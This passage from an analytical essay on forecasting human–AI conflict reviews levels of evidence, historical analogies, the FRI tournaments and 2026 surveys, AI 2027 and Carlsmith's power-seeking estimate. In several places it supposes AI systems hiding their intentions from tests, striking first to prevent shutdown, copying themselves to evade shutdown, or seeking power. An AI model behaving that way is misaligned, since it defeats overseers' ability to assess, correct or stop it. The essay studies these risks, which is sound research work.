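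This depends on the forecaster judging the test's quality sensibly, which may be hard. The test could even make the forecast worse. If dangerous systems recognised it and hid their intentions, it might flag only 10 percent of the conflicts, and trusting it completely would then raise the expected score to 0.0517.

The test's false alarm rate is easier to estimate than the share of conflicts it would catch. While conflict is rare, nearly all cases are peaceful, so the share of peaceful cases that the test flags will be close to the share of all cases that it flags. A forecaster can get a rough idea of this by running the test, but nobody can measure how many conflicts it would catch until some have happened. Fortunately, the false alarm rate has a large effect on the forecast. A test that caught every conflict but also flagged 20 percent of peaceful cases could raise the forecast only to 21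 percent. The forecast could reach 42 percent with a test that caught 70 percent of conflicts and flagged 5 percent of peaceful cases.

### What each level offers

Evidence from the three levels differs in when it is available and in how it goes wrong:

| Level | What a forecaster can observe today | Horizon at which it helps | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Growth in AI capabilities and computing power; control over data centres and off-switches | Several years to decades | It identifies a danger but not a date, and it overlooks leaders who gain privately from war |
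| National | Laws on AI, elections, competition between firms, a government's ability to inspect data centres | Months to several years | Institutions change, and nobody yet knows what institutions an AI side would have |
| Individual | Leaders' backgrounds and decisions; the behaviour of current AI systems in tests and in use | Days to a few years, until a new leader or model takes over | The person or model is replaced, or behaves differently in a real crisis |

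The levels also differ in how soon a forecaster discovers a mistake. A prediction about how the next model will behave in a standard test can fail within months, which gives the forecaster a chance to correct the method. A structural forecast for 2050 may look equally reasonable every year until then, even if it is wrong. Early feedback is an advantage of the individual level even for someone who mainly cares about the distant future, although a method that predicts test results well won't necessarily predict wars well.

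### The comparison brings a level with it

The starting figure of 5 percent in the example was an assumption. A real forecaster would need a source for it, usually a comparison with human history. Goldstein suggests several comparisons, likening AI systems to a rival state, a party in a civil war, an ethnic group and an enslaved population. The choice among these largely determines which causes the forecaster will study.

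A forecaster who compares humans and AI to rival states focuses on relative power. One of Goldstein's examples is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to prevent a shift in power. Rival states already have governments and armed forces, so a forecaster who starts from them may never ask whether an AI side would form.

A comparison with ethnic conflict shifts the focus to what happens inside a country. Goldstein cites research by Roger Petersen and Stuart Kaufman on why groups that have lived together peacefully begin to fight. Petersen emphasises people's fear when established hierarchies break down, and Kaufman emphasises their fear that their own group may not survive. In this comparison, growth in AI's power matters because it frightens people, rather than because it makes promises hard to believe, as in the bargaining model.

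With slave revolts, the forecaster would study how closely owners watch the enslaved, whether the enslaved can organise, and whether their rulers are united. The Haitian revolt began in 1791, during the French Revolution, and led to an independent state in 1804. This comparison depends mostly on institutions, but it also assumes that AI systems would resent their treatment as people do, which is a claim about their dispositions.

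Colonial conquest usually involved a large gap in power, and in a comparison with AI conflict, humans are likely to be the weaker side. But power was not the only cause of conquest. Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztec Empire with the help of many thousands of indigenous allies, and he had sailed to Mexico against the orders of the governor of Cuba. A forecaster could use his conquest to argue for studying relative power, internal divisions or individual commanders.

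Lists of conquests and revolts also can't provide a base rate, because they contain only the cases in which people fought. To estimate how often contact between unequal societies leads to conquest, a forecaster would have to include the contacts that led to trade, tribute or nothing much. To estimate how often slaves revolt, the forecaster would have to include the years without a revolt.

The choice of comparison can matter more than the evidence that follows it. Fearon and Laitin estimated the chance of civil war within a decade at 1 percent for a country near the top of the income range and 18 percent for one near the bottom. Suppose two forecasters use these as starting figures for an AI rebellion and then apply the disposition test from the worked example. A positive result raises the 1 percent forecast to only 3.4 percent, while a negative result still leaves the 18 percent forecast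 at 7.6 percent. A sensible forecaster would try several comparisons and report how much the resulting forecasts differ.

A comparison can also stop applying as conditions change. Cappelen and colleagues point out that peace between states depends partly on deterrence, which requires each side to be able to hurt the other. The record of rival states would therefore be a poor guide to conflict between humans and AI systems if those systems became vastly more powerful than humans.

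### What existing forecasts ask

The best-known forecasts of AI catastrophe come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters, who had unusually accurate records on earlier questions, and 89 experts on various risks. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000.

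These definitions mention no sides and no fighting, so participants had to decide who would do what. The main arguments, as Hadshar summarises them, were about AI systems themselves, such as whether they would become advanced enough, have a way to kill so many people, and have any reason to. Arguments about regulation and about whether humans would give AI control of critical systems involved institutions. The argument that AI systems might strike first to prevent a shutdown was at the structural level. Some teams also imagined AI systems fighting each other for resources and killing humans in the process. The published probabilities combine all of these, so nobody can recover how much each contributed.

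The institute could not score forecasts for 2100 in the usual way, so it rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. Those who did this well tended to give lower probabilities of disaster. Hadshar warns that superforecasters may have done better at this because they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts performed about equally on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, so their shorter-range results don't settle whom to trust either.

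#### Which evidence would change minds?

In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that after eight weeks the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 20 percent. Both groups' forecasts had changed only slightly.

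The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. That comparison is an extreme version of the structural view because it bases the forecast on a gap in ability alone. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

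The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown, but the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups on average. Beyond that question, the concerned group mostly wanted to know about alignment, while the sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or actual attempts by AI systems to gain power. Both groups therefore wanted a good deal of evidence about AI systems' dispositions, though of different kinds.

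Rosenberg and colleagues give examples of how informative such questions were. In one, a sceptic starts at 1 percent and moves to 3.4 or 0.4 percent, depending on the answer. In another, a concerned participant starts at 25 percent and moves to 6.2 or 29.7 percent. By their own estimates, the answers would lower these two people's expected Brier scores by about 1 and 5 percent, respectively. The imaginary disposition test lowered the expected score by 7 percent, so it probably overstated what one piece of evidence can do.

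In a related project, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people and produced 75 questions about AI risk, then asked eight skilled forecasters how each answer would change their estimate of human extinction. The most informative question, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet with an ineffectual response, was about 6 percent as informative as learning directly whether AI would cause extinction. The second was whether AI systems would take basic powers away from many people, for example by keeping at least 5 percent of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, and it scored 3.6 percent. A question about an attempt to gain power so serious that developers had to try to disable the system scored 1.6 percent. The best of the popular questions taken from forecasting websites scored only 0.3 percent.

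Eight people are too few to rank the levels by. Still, the top two questions combine what AI systems do with how institutions use or respond to them, and skilled forecasters found these questions more useful than one about a limit on computing power, which scored 0.1 percent.

#### The 2026 surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a large panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their answers from May and June. The experts' median probability of a catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 2 percent if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Their explanation for the difference was partly institutional. They said faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

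The survey also asked about smaller disasters that kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often expected these to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next. Many of these events would be accidents or attacks ordered by governments, not conflicts between humans and AI.

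Other questions were about institutions. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count because the company had already released the models. A forecaster who tracked only the question's official answer would have missed a significant use of government power over AI.

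*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes an earlier survey, from April and May, that mainly covered when advanced AI will arrive and how much it will change society. The survey is useful for estimating whether the systems will exist, but not for estimating whether there will be a conflict with them.

The main questions and median answers are these:

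| Forecast | Outcome | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Superforecasters 2.13%, AI experts 12% |
| 2022 tournament | AI reduces humanity below 5,000 people by 2100 | Superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3% |
| 2023 sceptics and concerned | AI causes extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, beginning by 2100 | Sceptics 0.12%, concerned 20% |
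| 2026 survey | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Experts 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid |
| 2026 survey | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70% |

Four of these questions concern mass death, extinction or collapse, and the last includes many accidents. None is about large-scale conflict. A war with AI systems that killed 20 million people, about as many as the First World War and roughly a quarter of 1 percent of today's population, would not count as a catastrophe.

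A forecast of catastrophe is therefore a poor substitute for a forecast of conflict. If K is a catastrophe and C is large-scale conflict, then

P(C) = P(K) × P(C | K) + (1 − P(K)) × P(C | no K).

Using the experts' 10 percent for P(K), and assuming that a quarter of catastrophes would involve sustained fighting, the total chance of conflict depends mostly on the chance of conflict if no catastrophe occurs, which none of these surveys asked about. If that chance is 5 percent, the total is 7 percent. If it is 20 percent, the total is 20.5 percent.

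#### AI 2027

A written scenario has to specify who does what. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, its Chinese rival, their governments and a series of increasingly capable AI systems. Competition between the two countries, a structural cause, drives the story, but the turning point comes when a small committee finds signs that the American company's leading system is misaligned and has to decide whether to slow down. The story then splits into one ending where the race continues and AI systems kill nearly everyone, and another where the company slows down and humans survive.

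*AI 2027* thus uses all three levels and shows how its authors think the levels fit together. It is still mainly about loss of control. In the violent ending, the AI systems win so quickly that the killing is hardly a sustained conflict in Goldstein's sense.

As time passes, anyone can check the scenario's dated claims about AI capabilities. If the claims prove accurate, they would support its picture of how fast AI's power grows, but they could not show which ending is more likely, because both endings share the same history up to the committee's decision. Adding detail also makes a scenario less likely. If a scenario has ten steps and each is 80 percent likely given the ones before, the whole scenario has about an 11 percent chance of happening.

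Even a detailed forecast can leave out something important. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticises the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, for not mentioning a possible war over Taiwan in its general forecasts of AI progress. The post accepts that a model may leave out such shocks, but argues that forecasters should say so and estimate how likely the shocks are. This is reasonable, since Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and a war there could delay the AI systems being forecast.

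### Multiplying steps or averaging models

One way to combine levels is to break the path to conflict into steps and estimate each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this for the risk that AI systems seek power by 2070. Hadshar gives his estimates:

- a 65 percent chance that it becomes feasible to build powerful AI systems that plan and act strategically;
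- an 80 percent chance of strong incentives to build and use them;
- a 40 percent chance that systems which don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones which do but still look attractive to use;
- a 65 percent chance that some of the systems in use then seek power and do enormous damage, for example more than a trillion dollars' worth.

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 14 percent. The step about incentives concerns firms and governments, while the last two mostly concern the dispositions of AI systems, so a reader who disagrees with the estimate can identify which step they dispute.

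The weakness of this method is that small errors in the same direction add up. Raising each of Carlsmith's figures by 10 percentage points would make the result 25 percent, and lowering each by 10 points would make it 6 percent.

The steps can also leave out some paths to conflict. Kempkey and colleagues use two formulas for how smaller wars could lead to a war between great powers. One covers a single war that great powers join, escalate and fail to pull back from. The other covers how smaller wars together make crises between great powers more common. A forecaster of AI conflict could similarly estimate both the chance that one dispute over an off-switch escalates and the effect of many small disputes on trust between humans and AI systems.

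Cappelen and colleagues list the ways humanity could survive powerful AI, such as successful alignment, and estimate the chance that all of them fail. Leonard Dung objected that this gives only an upper bound, because any way to survive missing from the list makes the result too high. He suggested pairing it with a direct estimate of the routes to disaster, which would give a lower bound. Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle, but argue that the error will be small if the list is good, as when someone estimates whether a friend will come to a party by listing the likely reasons for staying away. The comparison is less reassuring for AI, because people have more experience of parties to draw on when making the list. The two bounds would still be useful to a forecaster of conflict, because a wide gap between them would show how much the lists leave out.

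Instead of multiplying steps, a forecaster can build a separate model at each level and average the results. Suppose a structural model gives a 2 percent chance of conflict and a national one gives 20 percent, for an average of 11 percent. Whether or not conflict happens, the average's squared error will be 0.0081 lower than the mean of the two models' squared errors. This follows from arithmetic and needs no evidence about wars. The better model may still beat the average, but the forecaster doesn't know in advance which model is better. The models must also estimate the probability of the same event, because averaging a 10 percent chance of catastrophe with a 5 percent chance of war doesn't give a meaningful estimate of either.

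### Counting one cause twice

Rapid growth in AI's power can appear at every level of analysis. At the structural level, it creates a commitment problem. At the national level, it threatens jobs, which makes AI systems tempting scapegoats. At the individual level, it may make a particular president afraid to wait. A forecaster who raises the estimate for each of these reasons may be counting the same fact three times.

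Suppose the worked example has a second warning sign, such as a sharp rise in political hostility towards AI, that is as accurate as the disposition test, with the same 70 and 20 percent rates. If the two signs are independent apart from their link to conflict, a positive result on both raises the forecast from 5 to 39 percent. If one surge in AI capabilities always sets off both signs together, the second adds no information and the forecast should stay at 15.6 percent. Treating the signs as independent when they are duplicates gives an expected Brier score of 0.0570, which is worse than the 0.0475 from ignoring both. If they are independent, using both lowers the score to 0.0390.

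Averaging avoids counting the same evidence twice, but it can give independent evidence too little weight. If two models each give 15.6 percent, their average is also 15.6 percent, which is right if they rely on the same evidence but much too low if their evidence is independent. A forecaster who can't tell how closely two signs are linked may do best with a figure between the average and the one that treats the signs as independent.

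Forecasters often can't tell how strongly the events they forecast are related. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* acknowledges that its questions about AI are presumably related but that nobody knows how strongly, so it can't predict how participants would react if several of the events happened together. Kempkey and colleagues have the same problem with the spread of AI capabilities, which drives several of their paths to catastrophe. Counting it in each path could make the total too high, but ignoring how the paths reinforce each other could make it too low. They note the shared causes but don't try to correct for either error.

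Adding up separate risks raises a similar problem. In the 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, if AI progress is rapid, at 15 percent from any cause and 10 percent from AI. Those who attributed a larger share of the risk to AI argued that it was becoming part of every route to disaster. A nuclear war that began after an AI system gave bad advice could then appear under both nuclear weapons and AI, and adding the two risks would count it twice.

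A forecaster can check for this by imagining that the news arrives in a different order. Someone who already knows that AI's power is growing fast, and has raised the forecast accordingly, should hardly change it after a report of job losses that only confirms that AI systems have become more capable. The report does add new information if it shows that a governing party now plans to win the next election by promising to seize data centres.
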